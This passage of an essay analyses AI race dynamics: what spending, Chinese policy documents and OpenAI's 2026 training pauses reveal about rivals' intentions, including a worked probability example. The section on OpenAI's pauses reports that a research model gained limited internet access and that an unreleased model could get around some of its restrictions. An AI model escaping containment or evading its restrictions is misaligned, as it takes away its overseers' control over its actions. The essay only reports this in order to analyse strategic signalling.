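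Spending is easier to see, but it reflects past beliefs as well as present ones. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five large American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. Rivals learn about a company's beliefs when it signs a lease but learn almost nothing when it pays the rent, as with the two-year laboratory contract in the earlier example.

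### Whether China is running the same race

Evidence of what a rival can do does not establish what it is trying to do. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing toward the same goal. In *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence for this claim.

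Much of what China's government has done since then fits more than one interpretation. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. A government that mainly wanted economic growth would adopt such a plan, and so would one that wanted growth now and superintelligence later. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, though they might do so because they want to build it, fear that someone else will, or both.

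American officials make the mistake Kydd warns about when they assume that China must be racing because America is. They treat an act that fear could explain as proof of ambition. Those who assume the opposite, because Chinese plans are mostly about factories, could also be wrong. In Germany, visible work on reactors continued after the bomb project ended in 1942. The reverse is equally possible, with a secret project hidden behind a programme that looks entirely commercial.

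### OpenAI's two pauses

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two AI companies favoured a joint pause in principle. In August and September, OpenAI paused some of its work twice on its own. Axios reported on August 18 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this second pause and new rules that keep frontier training off the live internet.

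A rival trying to learn from these pauses has a problem like the one in the theory of committed racers. A pause is better evidence than a speech because stopping takes money and time, but it is evidence about one particular choice. A company that would never give up the race might still stop for eleven days to repair a containment failure, because a worse accident could set it back much further. Suppose such a company would pause after an incident like this with probability 0.6, and one willing to join a lasting slowdown would pause with probability 0.9. A rival that had put the chance that OpenAI is willing at 30% should then raise it to only 39%.

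The announcement also revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to get around some of its restrictions. A competitor could take this as a warning about the technology or as a sign that OpenAI was ahead. The first would be a reason to slow down and the second a reason to speed up, and a rival that believed both might speed up.

Nothing on record shows that the pauses led to the calls for a slowdown that several heads of AI companies backed that September, or that another company halted its training in response. The timing alone can't establish either. A competitor might also have slowed down without telling anyone. OpenAI would then have been in the position of the Allies after June 1942, racing a rival that had already stopped.
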